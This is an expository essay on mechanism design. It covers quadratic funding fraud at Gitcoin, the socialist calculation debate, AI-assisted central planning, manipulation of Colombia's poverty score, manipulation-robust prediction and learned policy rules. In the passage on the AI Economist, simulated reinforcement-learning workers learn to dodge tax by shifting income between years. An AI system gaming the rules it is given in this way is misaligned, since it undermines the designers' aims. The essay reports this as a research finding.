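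If a hundred people each give $1, the square roots of their donations add up to 100, and the project receives the square of that sum, $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, and the project receives $100. A matching fund pays the difference between what donors give and what the project receives, which is $9,900 in the first case and nothing in the second.

The formula counteracts free riding. Let c be a person's gift and S the sum of the square roots of all the gifts.

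1. An extra dollar from her raises the project's funding by S/√c dollars. In the case of a hundred $1 gifts, that is $100.
2. She keeps giving until the benefit to her of an extra dollar's gift is worth exactly a dollar. At that point, each dollar of project funding is worth √c/S to her.
3. The square roots of all the gifts add up to S, so when these values are added over all donors, they come to 1.
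4. An extra dollar of funding is therefore worth exactly a dollar to the donors as a group, so the amount of funding is efficient.

With ordinary donations, giving would stop once an extra dollar was worth a dollar to the keenest donor alone, however many others also benefited.

The matching money comes from taxes or an outside sponsor, so this is consistent with the theorem that large groups cannot fund public goods by consent. The efficiency result assumes that donors ignore the cost of the match. Buterin and colleagues found that if taxpayers fund the match and can also pay to reduce a project's funding, funding may stop when an extra dollar is still worth about $2. A sponsor with a limited budget has to scale the match down. If it pays a tenth of the full match, funding for a popular project stops when an extra dollar would still be worth $10. For a project with thousands of beneficiaries,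 this is still a large improvement on ordinary donations.

False identities are more damaging. Suppose the fund pays a tenth of the amount the formula gives, and one woman poses as 20 donors who each give $1 to her own project. The formula gives $400 and the fund pays $40, so she doubles her $20. In most real rounds the project also keeps the donations, so she gets her $20 back and any match is profit. Buterin and colleagues wrote that without control over fraud the system "simply cannot get off the ground".

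They were less worried about large cartels. Suppose a hundred people each give $1,000 to a sham project and split the proceeds equally. A fund that pays a tenth of the amount set by the formula gives the project $1 million, so each member profits by $9,000. But a member who secretly gives nothing still receives $9,801, which is $801 more than she would have made by contributing. Every member has the same incentive to cheat, so the cartel may fall apart.

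Collusion is harder to break up in small groups that meet repeatedly. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) describes two project owners who each have $100 to give. If each gives $100 to their own project, neither project gets a match. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project receives $200. Either owner could cheat by taking the other's $50 and giving nothing back, but the same projects can enter many rounds, and the cheated partner can refuse to cooperate next time.

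### Gitcoin's experience

Gitcoin, an organization that funds open-source software, has run many of the largest trials of quadratic funding. At first it flagged suspicious accounts but added its own money so that no project received less than expected. Gitcoin called this paying the "fraud tax". Later it began to "squelch" suspicious accounts, so their donations no longer affected the match.

The table compares the share of donors that Gitcoin flagged in four rounds in 2021 and 2022 with the share it estimated were really false, based on human reviews of samples. The figures come from Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* and *GR14 Governance Brief*.

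| Round | Donors flagged (%) | Estimated share that were false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| 13 | 12.4 | 14.1 |
| 14 | 35.9 | 22.1 |

In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 accounts and estimated that about 9,900 were false, so it probably excluded at least 6,000 honest donors. It had cut human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000 to save $10,000 to $15,000, which left its software with less training data. Many of the false accounts belonged to people who wanted free tokens that projects might later give to their supporters. Their donations diverted matching funds, though that wasn't their aim.

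In round 15, Gitcoin flagged a third of all donations, which made up 17 per cent of the money. It also investigated a ring of 33 projects with about $250,000 in matching funds between them.

The obvious defence is "proof of personhood", a check that each account belongs to a different person. A system can ask for government documents, scan people's irises or have people who know each other vouch for one another. Gitcoin's version, Passport, collected "stamps" from services such as Google and GitHub, along with some designed to verify unique humans. But Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* reported that 58 per cent of the users it squelched in that round had Passports. Stricter checks would have kept out more honest people too. In an example from the round 14 brief, 20 of 100 accounts are false, but a demanding check fully admits only 20 of the 100 and gives partial credit to another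 20, so a system meant to give many people influence gives it to a few. Even a perfect check cannot stop someone from paying real people to donate as instructed.

Gitcoin has since changed the formula itself. Its newer rule, connection-oriented cluster matching, gives less weight to donors who behave alike. If the hundred people who each gave $1 counted as a single donor, their project would receive $100 instead of $10,000. But a real community can look like a ring of false accounts. In Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), a user asked why one project had raised $80 from 41 people and received a match of $5,298, while another had raised $250 from 79 people and received $356. A staff member told other disappointed projects that the rule favoured those with a wide range of donors, and that Gitcoin encouraged projects to ask their supporters to give to others as well.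 Donors who care about only one project therefore have a reason to give to others they don't care about.

That round matched $95,000 of donations with $600,000, so the temptation to cheat was large. Gitcoin removed two projects for rewarding their donors. Another user claimed that some successful projects had sent money to accounts with Passports, and that these accounts had donated more than 99 per cent of it back and made token gifts elsewhere. Gitcoin said it was investigating. If the claim is true, these projects got around both defences.

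In the next round, in October 2025, donors needed a minimum Passport score and had to give more than $1. The organizers also searched for remaining false accounts by hand, but Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) reports that removing them made no practical difference once cluster matching was applied. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show the effect of accounts that the search missed. A separate round for privacy projects, which Gitcoin helped organize, used secret voting so that anyone who paid for a vote could not check whether they had got it.

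By 2026 the formula was one part of a more complicated system. Another organization, Giveth, ran a round for Ethereum security projects with a matching pool of 637 ether, Ethereum's currency. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026), written by a media partner of Giveth, reports that reviewers accepted 134 of more than 250 applications. The organizers gave recognized security experts four times the usual weight, excluded groups of suspicious accounts, limited each project to 5 per cent of the pool and guaranteed every project a minimum. About 3,900 people donated, and one sponsor supplied 500 of the 637 ether in the matching pool. Reviewers, experts and a sponsor therefore strongly influenced where the money went.

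dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, in *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, put the total distributed through quadratic funding and related schemes at more than $150 million. They list as unresolved whose preferences should count, when to pay, and how to measure what the money achieved. Without an answer to the last question, nobody can say whether quadratic funding chose better projects than an ordinary grant committee would have. Gitcoin itself entered 2026 with a smaller team and about $20 million, and Gitcoin's *2026 strategy* planned a round that would combine grants with investments.

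### Weyl's case against expert designers

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) criticized the professional culture he had been trained in. By technocracy he means leaving most of government and policy to experts selected on merit. He objects that every formal model leaves something out, and that the people who live under a rule often know what is missing. He therefore argues that designers should keep rules simple enough for those people to understand, criticize and change. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl (2020) set out what he saw as the main failings of *Radical Markets*.

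The FCC's incentive auction illustrates Weyl's concern, because the proof that owners would bid honestly did not cover those with several stations. Cluster matching has a different problem. Project owners who had followed the rules still had to ask the organizers why they received so little.

Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, replied that people use the word "technocracy" only for policies they dislike, and that supporters call the same policies evidence-based. Weyl's answer, which Alexander published as *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, began with concessions. Another reply, *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat*, applied the label to Weyl himself, who had helped write a Harvard Covid-19 plan. It judged that plan much worse than the response of Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, whose work Weyl admired. Strange Loop Canon's *On Scott contra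 Weyl* took a middle position, leaving physics and medicine to experts but preferring simple and flexible methods in fields where outsiders can't easily tell an expert from a crank.

This exchange leaves unresolved a conflict between keeping the rule simple and protecting it from fraud. Anyone can check the original quadratic funding formula with a calculator, but a person with a hundred accounts can exploit it to take matching funds. Defences against this fraud make the rule harder for honest users to follow and return decisions to the experts who run it. Publishing more about how the rule works can reduce this conflict. After the 2026 security round, Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security* announced a public dashboard on which anyone can change the settings and see how the match would have shifted. Project owners can use it to argue for a different rule, though cheats can also use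 it to test their next attempt.

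## Planning an economy by computation

People still buy and sell most goods under self-assessed taxes and quadratic payments, but under full central planning a public body owns the mines, factories and railways and decides what each one makes and receives. Economists have argued for a century about whether any such body could do this sensibly. This dispute, called the socialist calculation debate, began with a question about prices.

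### Prices for goods that nobody sells

*Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises, 1920) opened the debate. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises accepted that a socialist state could have money and a market in consumer goods. If it gave everyone coupons for beer and cinema tickets, people would swap them and rates of exchange would emerge. But the state would never sell a coal mine or a blast furnace, so these would have no prices.

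Mises asked how a state that planned its economy without prices would decide whether to build a railway. The line would save fuel and labour on transport, but building it would use up iron, coal, machines and more labour. A private company can compare the savings with the expense in money. The planners would have only a list of tonnes and hours, which they could not add together.

Counting everything in hours of labour doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores whether materials are scarce. Suppose one product takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to extract. Another takes nine hours of work and one unit of the material. Both take ten hours of labour in total, but the first uses twice as much of the material.

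Mises also considered letting a state coal syndicate sell to a state iron syndicate. He thought this would produce real prices only if each syndicate owned its assets, and then the system would no longer be socialist.

### Lange's pricing rule

In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone had described a planned economy as a system of equations, but he thought nobody could solve them in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to both men in 1936–37 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. Jacek Kochanowicz summarizes Lange's scheme in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay:

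1. Households buy consumer goods in an ordinary market.
2. The board announces a price for every input, such as steel.
3. Each state firm takes these prices as given, chooses the cheapest method of production, and expands until making one more unit would cost as much as it sells for.
4. If firms want more steel than there is, the board raises the price. If steel piles up, the board lowers it.

Steel then has a price that reflects its scarcity, although no private person owns a steelworks. Lange expected incomes to be more equal than under capitalism, because nobody would live off income from capital. He also expected long-term investment to be steadier. He suggested that the board put up a statue of Mises for making socialists face the problem.

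Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, answered in 1940 that the board would need a great many inspectors. A manager may have little reason to keep costs down, and to check that he chose the cheapest method, an inspector would have to work out what the other methods would have cost. If managers' pay depended on profit, the manager of a steelworks with no rivals could also hold back output until the board noticed a shortage and raised the price.

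### Knowledge that stays local

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the main difficulty is that no single mind has the facts to put into the equations, rather than that the equations are hard to solve. Many of the useful facts concern a particular time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a steamer about to sail half empty. These facts change daily, and they are lost when statisticians lump together goods that differ in quality or location. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" must make the decisions that depend on them.

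That person also needs news from elsewhere, which prices can supply. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises and thousands of firms use less tin, though hardly any of them know why. Lange's board could also raise the price of tin. Hayek's argument therefore counts against the board only if the board changes prices more slowly than traders would, or sets one price for goods that traders would price differently.

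Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter (1974) and James Jordan (1982) turned part of this argument into a theorem about how many numbers people must exchange to confirm that an allocation is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than if they had refused to trade.

When 100 people trade eleven goods, with prices measured in units of the eleventh, a market needs ten prices, plus the amounts of ten goods that each of 99 people buys or sells. The amount of the eleventh good follows from what each person can afford, and the last person's trades follow from everyone else's. So 10 + 99 × 10 = 1,000 numbers are enough, and nobody has to describe how they rank every possible basket of goods. Mount and Reiter showed that no other procedure can work with fewer numbers, and Jordan showed that only competitive prices can work with so few.

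Ova (2026) stresses in *Crisis without Collapse* that the theorem requires no side effects such as smoke, no economies of scale and no goods that come only in large units. It also requires each person to respond using only their own information. The theorem is about how many numbers are needed to check an allocation, not how long it takes to find one, and it assumes that people answer honestly. The result is about prices rather than private ownership, since Lange's board could use the same 1,000 numbers.

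### The plan as a computing problem

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to calculate prices for inputs that nobody trades. He treated a plan as a linear programme, in which planners choose product quantities x to maximize total value c·x, subject to the resource limits Ax ≤ b. The matrix A contains the amount of each resource used per unit of each product, and b lists the amount of each resource available.

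Suppose a state has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 months of labour for making boilers and pumps. A boiler takes 2 tonnes and 1 month and is worth 4 to its users. A pump takes 1 tonne and 2 months and is worth 5. With x₁ boilers and x₂ pumps, the planners maximize

4x₁ + 5x₂, subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 80.

The best plan is 40 boilers and 20 pumps, worth 260. One more tonne of steel would raise this total by 1, and one more month of labour would raise it by 2. Planners can use these "shadow prices" to make the kind of choice that Mises thought impossible without a market. For example, they should reject a boiler design that saves a tonne of steel but takes an extra month of labour, because the extra labour would lower the total by 2 and the saved steel would raise it by only 1.

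The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued in 1993 that computers had made detailed planning practical. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes their plan as combining physical units, labour accounting and repeated balancing.

To see how balancing works, suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and making a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel. Consumers want 90 tonnes of steel. Making it takes 45 tonnes of coal, which takes another 9 tonnes of steel, which takes another 4.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals settle at 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. Fernández Salguero ran ninety rounds of this kind of calculation for 2,600 sectors in about 0.008 seconds.

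Finding the best plan takes much longer than balancing one. Ova, an independent researcher who argues in a preprint that planning cannot permanently replace prices, assumes a problem with 10 billion variables and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. An older method, whose work grows as the number of variables to the power 3.5, would take about three billion years. The best theoretical bound that Ova cites has an exponent of about 2.37, which would reduce the time to six days. That bound depends on how fast large matrices can be multiplied. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier 2026) describes the proof OpenAI released that November, which puts the exponent for matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4, so the six-day estimate is out of date.

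Even the older estimate is a long way from the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that a fully checked plan for the following year would be ready in 30,000 years, with the help of computers. (Yuri Maltsev retells it in a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay.)

A fast calculation is of little use if the figures are months old. In the early 1970s, Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried to shorten the delay with Project Cybersyn, which the British management theorist Stafford Beer designed. State-run factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and software picked out unusual changes so that managers could deal with trouble early. The project never calculated a best plan for the whole economy. A military coup ended it in 1973.

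### Investments that cannot be divided

The solution to a linear programme can include a fraction of a project that can only be built whole. Suppose planners have 10 to invest. A port costs 6 and would be worth 9, and two power stations cost 5 each and would be worth 7 each. The port gives the best return per unit spent, so the solution is the port and four-fifths of a power station. Rounding down leaves only the port, worth 9, but the best plan using whole projects is to build both power stations, worth 14.

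No price of capital would lead separate managers to choose this plan either. At any price low enough to make the power stations worthwhile, the port is worthwhile too, and the three projects together cost 16. Markets and Lange's board therefore have the same difficulty.

With many such projects, planners face a problem called integer programming. It is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Software often finds good answers anyway, as it did when the FCC fitted television stations into fewer channels. Ova also points out that markets find only a workable approximation of the best plan, so it is unfair to demand a perfect answer only from planners.

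### Getting honest figures

Faster computers don't help if the figures are false, and Soviet managers had good reason to overstate how much material they needed. Suppose the manager of the boiler plant claims that each boiler takes 3 tonnes of steel instead of 2. The best plan then appears to be 24 boilers and 28 pumps, worth 236 instead of 260. His target falls from 40 boilers to 24, and he receives 72 tonnes of steel when he needs only 48.

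Users have a reason to exaggerate too. Suppose a board shares out 100 tonnes of cement in proportion to what people request, and two building sites need 50 and 100 tonnes. If both are honest, the smaller site gets 33 tonnes. If it asks for 100, it gets 50, so the larger site has reason to ask for 200. Since there is no penalty for asking for more, the requests keep growing until the board can learn nothing from them.

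The board could give each site a fixed budget and charge for each tonne of cement. A site would then request another tonne only if it was worth more to the site than the charge, and the board could adjust the charge until requests totalled 100 tonnes. But this charge is a price. Ova concludes that planners cannot learn people's true wants and costs without making them choose within a limited budget, however powerful the planners' computers are.

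That conclusion is too sweeping, because a planner can sometimes get accurate information without charging a price. Under the uniform rule for sharing machine time, nobody paid and nobody gained by lying, although the rule relied on each person having an ideal amount. An engineer can visit the boiler plant and measure how much steel it uses. Where a price is necessary, it need not involve private owners or ordinary money. Food banks, for example, bid for donated food with shares that buy nothing else.

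Ova also relies on the theorems of Hurwicz and of Myerson and Satterthwaite, but these limit markets as much as plans. In a large market, a consumer gains little by misreporting demand to whoever sets prices so that supply equals demand, and a planning board could set those prices. The board would have more trouble with producers, because only one or two factories may make a particular part.

### Learning from market data

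Ova argues that if planners used AI to predict what people want, instead of asking them, the predictions would depend on records of people spending limited budgets in markets. If planners abolished the markets, there would be no new records, and the old ones would gradually stop being useful. Mises made a similar point in 1920. He thought a socialist state could rely for a while on habits left over from the market, and that the state enterprises of his day improved by copying private ones.

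Ova presents this as an argument, not a theorem, and it is weaker against schemes that keep part of the market. Lange's scheme and Cockshott and Cottrell's both keep shops with real prices, so planners would still learn what shoppers choose. But factories in Cockshott and Cottrell's scheme would not buy their machinery and materials, so there would be no record of what they would pay for them.

### A simulated contest

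Fernández Salguero, also an independent author, reports a simulation that compares a planner with two kinds of market. Each simulated economy has 150 sectors. The planner sees demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, balances the sectors as in the steel and coal example, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, 140 firms adjust output over ten rounds as prices respond to shortages. The second market has steadier prices and larger reserves. A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution.

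Across ten simulated economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the market with reserves and 0.31 for the ordinary market. The planner did best in all ten. Much of the preprint is a list of ways in which the set-up favours it:

- The planner knows which sectors supply which and plans accordingly. The firms have no such information and don't trade inputs with each other.
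- In a typical run, 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm at all, and no firm can enter them.
- The planner's score for violating people's rights is fixed at zero.
- The planner has a rule for protecting essential supplies, which the scoring rewards, but the markets have no equivalent.
- The scoring treats the planner's whole output as available to consumers, including the part that other sectors use up, such as the 10 tonnes of steel that go to the coal mines.

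The simulation examines honest reporting only in a side test, which compares a case where everyone is truthful with one where everyone exaggerates. It does not test whether one person could gain by being the only one to lie. Exaggerators receive a heavy penalty, based on an audit that nobody can corrupt. Fernández Salguero concludes that the simulation does not show that planning is better in practice, and proposes a fairer version in which firms and planners have the same technology and both have to discover what people want.

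### When a head office can own local knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. Their model could describe a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each of the three can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Their effort depends on what they could earn if the partnership broke down, and therefore on who owns the cafés.

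Headquarters and the two managers divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what they would add across every order in which the three could join. The two managers cannot work together without headquarters. A manager's reward for extra effort is therefore 1/3 of what the effort adds when all three work together, plus 1/6 of what it adds when she works only with headquarters, plus 1/2 of what it adds when she works alone.

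1. The first part is the same whoever owns the cafés, so only the other two matter. Let her extra effort add 1 when she and headquarters run just her café.
2. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies this by λ. But on her own she has no café and adds nothing. The two parts come to λ/6.
3. If she owns her café, she can achieve a fraction α of the value without headquarters. The two parts come to 1/6 + α/2.
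4. Central ownership gives her more reason to work if λ/6 is larger than 1/6 + α/2, which means λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has more reason to work when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is then more productive.

If α is 0.2, central ownership is sure to be better once coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 per cent.

Suppose a café is useless without what its manager knows, and she cannot pass it on. When headquarters works with only one manager, it gains nothing from owning the other café, so the gain from coordinating the two disappears. The managers should then own their cafés, as Hayek's argument implies. But if AI can turn what they know into records and models that headquarters can own, the case for central ownership returns.

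AI may also let headquarters handle more information. If there are N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them, central ownership is sure to be better when

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must be above 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of the cafés, but only above 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find signs of this shift before modern AI. In the 1980s, shops in the Mrs. Fields Cookies chain followed instructions from a head-office computer system on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982, but only about a quarter by 2017. Large chains have other advantages, though, such as buying in bulk. They also buy and sell at market prices, so their success shows that planning can work inside a firm but doesn't show that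 it could replace markets.

The model is more about control of assets than about honest reporting. Once knowledge can be copied, headquarters in the model simply acquires it. In practice, a manager who expects to lose her café or face a higher sales target has reason to withhold her best ideas or alter the records.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the paper, Goldfarb replies that knowledge could also move outwards. Head offices often have the hard-to-explain skills, such as marketing and managing suppliers, while local staff follow a manual. With AI, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely, as the internet did, and doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move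 outwards, but expect central control to keep its advantage where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other.

The economist Daron Acemoglu had already raised other objections to AI planning in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. Even if AI could do all the market's calculations, planners might not use them for the public's benefit. Acemoglu argues that Stalin used the information he had to extract as much grain as possible, so a lack of information did not cause the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Hayek was also concerned with how people create new knowledge as conditions change, and processing existing data does not replace that.

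Finally, Acemoglu argues that large AI companies already centralize information in market economies, and that much of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. He therefore thinks that keeping knowledge decentralized may now require regulation, although people have used Hayek's arguments for decades to oppose regulation.

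## Scoring formulas and rules found by machine learning

Many governments already use formulas to allocate benefits. An interviewer asks a family about its home, schooling and income, a program turns the answers into a score, and the score determines whether the family gets help. These formulas need much less information than a planning board, which would need figures from every factory. More recently, researchers have used computers to search for better rules than people have thought of. Under both kinds of rule, people who know or guess how the rule works can change the information it uses.

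### Colombia's poverty score

From 1994, Colombia interviewed poorer households and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipalities did the interviews and processed the answers. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the records of about 18 million people.

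At first, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held far more interviews around mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government gave local officials the formula. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above the cut-off of 47 than just below it, and the gap grew until 2003. Ordinary household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which a low score brought no benefit, show no such gap.

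One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 per cent fell below the cut-off, compared with half of people in a 1993 national survey. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had usually changed the answers, and the software had then calculated the scores from them.

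The drop at 47 was larger in places with closely fought mayoral elections, but only in the six months before a vote. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Some of them may have been poor people the formula had missed, so the money may not all have been wasted.

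In 2003 Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating this version too. Families can do this without help from officials. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found households in Georgia bunching at a benefit cut-off and traced this to the households themselves. Secrecy also prevents honest families from checking why the government turned them down.

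### Rules that allow for faking

Computer scientists study this problem under the name "strategic classification". The scorer first chooses a rule, taking into account how people will respond to it. People then decide how much to change their behaviour, which takes effort or money.

Suppose an office pays families according to an indicator that would equal their true need if nobody faked it. The office pays β per point, plus or minus a fixed amount. Adding s false points costs a family s²/(2g), where g is larger for families who find faking easier.

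1. A family gains βs − s²/2g from faking, which is highest when s = βg. The more weight the office puts on the indicator, the more people fake it.
2. If g were the same for everyone, all families would add the same number of points, and the office could simply subtract them. The harm comes from differences in g, because a skilled faker gets more than an honest family with the same need.
3. Suppose need has a variance of 1, g has a variance of 2, and the two are unrelated. If the office chooses the fixed amount well, the average squared error in its payments is (1 − β)² + 2β⁴. The first term comes from giving real need too little weight, and the second from faking.

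Giving the indicator full weight (β = 1) produces an error of 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring it and paying everyone the same. The best weight, 1/2, cuts the error to 3/8.

A common alternative in industry is to keep the rule secret and refit it to new data when it stops working. An office that started with a weight of 1 would move to 0.33, 0.82 and 0.43, and eventually settle at about 0.59, with an error of 0.41. The office misses the best weight because each time it refits, it treats the amount of faking in the latest data as fixed, although a lower weight would have reduced the faking.

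Refitting a rule as people respond to it may also never produce stable weights. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulated a rule with three indicators, the most informative of which was also the easiest to fake. Ordinary statistical fitting gave that indicator nearly all the weight, and the average squared error rose from 0.25 to about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. Repeated refitting alternated between high and low weights on that indicator, with errors between about 1,100 and 8,400. A rule designed to account for the faking had an error of about 7.

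When a rule uses several indicators, the best version usually gives less weight to those that are easy to fake, unless the people who should get more also find faking easiest, because faking then reveals something useful about them. Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable, though it is manageable under some assumptions about how hard the indicators are to fake.

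### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested this approach on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya use records of phone activity to decide whom to lend to, and borrowers have learned to exploit this. According to a news report that Björkegren and colleagues cite, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them. The experiment had three parts:

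1. For some weeks, people used their phones as usual, with no reward for changing anything.
2. In other weeks, the app paid each person for one randomly chosen behaviour. One offer that Björkegren and colleagues list was 3 shillings, or about 3 cents, for each text message sent after 6 p.m. The responses showed how costly each behaviour was to fake. The same payment per action increased texts about 14 times as much as calls.
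3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people who used their phones like, for example, a high earner. It assigned them at random to an ordinary rule or one that allowed for faking, and either hid the rule or showed it with a calculator.

The ordinary rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalized outgoing texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the penalty for outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, and dropped incoming texts.

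Across all the characteristics the app tried to predict, the typical error in payments was $3.78 when the ordinary rule was secret. Showing people that rule raised the error by 23 per cent, to $4.64. When people were shown the robust rule instead, the error was $4.13, only 9.3 per cent above that of the secret ordinary rule. For income alone, the difference between the two published rules was not statistically reliable. Phone use also explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, so the experiment shows how to protect a prediction from gaming but provides little support for using this particular prediction to find poor people.

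The method would have helped less in Colombia. It works because some answers are harder to fake than others, but a clerk who enters the data can change any answer just as easily, so no choice of weights protects a formula from this kind of manipulation.

### Simulated workers and a tax-setter that learns

A second line of research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn higher rewards. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) applied it to taxpayers and a tax-setter at the same time.

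1. Four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some earn more per house than others.
2. Each worker learns to maximize the value of its coins, which counts for less as it gets richer, minus the cost of its labour.
3. At the start of each of ten tax years, the tax-setter chooses a rate for each income band. It can observe trades but not skills. The simulation shares out the revenue equally.
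4. The tax-setter learns to maximize a measure of welfare, which in one version is equality multiplied by total output.

Learning is unstable when the workers and the tax-setter learn at the same time, because a new tax changes which work pays, so workers change what they do, which in turn changes which tax is best. The researchers therefore exposed the workers to largely random taxes before the tax-setter started learning.

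They compared the results with economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula for the best income tax. In a very simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the program found almost the same taxes. In the larger simulation, its taxes scored higher than the formula's on equality times output, by 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. One reason is that the formula leaves out trade between workers. When a high tax discouraged the best builder, it bought less wood and stone, and the poorer workers who gathered them lost income.

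The workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins and 10 per cent above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 60. The learned taxes allowed this because their rates fell in some higher bands, but they still outperformed the alternatives. The workers did not shift income this way under a version of the American federal schedule, in which rates rise with income.

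Unlike real taxpayers, the simulated workers could not hide income, emigrate or lobby the tax-setter. Zheng and colleagues warned that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system". In a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), the researchers wrote that they did not endorse using the learned policies in real policymaking.

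### A sharing rule that wins votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) recruited real people and let them judge the result. Their game has four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

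Suppose the rich player gives 5 of their 10 coins and the others each give both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and three familiar rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin given, so people free-ride. The second rule removes the temptation to free-ride but preserves the inequality. Under the third, the rich player keeps 5 coins and ends up with 7.5 in total, but would have had 10 by giving nothing.

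To find something better, the researchers went through a cycle:

1. They recorded thousands of people playing the game.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted.
3. A reinforcement-learning program adjusted the sharing rule to win as many votes as possible from these imitation players.
4. New groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival, then voted on which to play again. The researchers used the new data to improve the imitation players, and repeated the process.

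The learned rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against the second rule and 54.5 per cent against the third. When the poorer players had the least, it had no reliable lead over the third rule. It also won 63.3 per cent against human referees, who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote. The learned rule broadly followed the third rule but paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins.

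Training the rule on human data mattered. When the researchers trained another version on simulated players who maximized their own earnings, it favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the rich player stopped contributing, and everyone lost. In a vote among 736 people, 57.2 per cent preferred the rule trained on human play.

The game gave people few ways to cheat apart from free riding. A rule's chance of being played again equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. More importantly, players could not hide how many coins they had. If the rich player in the example could pretend to have only 5 coins, the gift of 5 would count as everything they had, and the payout under the third rule would rise from 2.5 to 4.4. A government using such a rule would first have to find out what people own.

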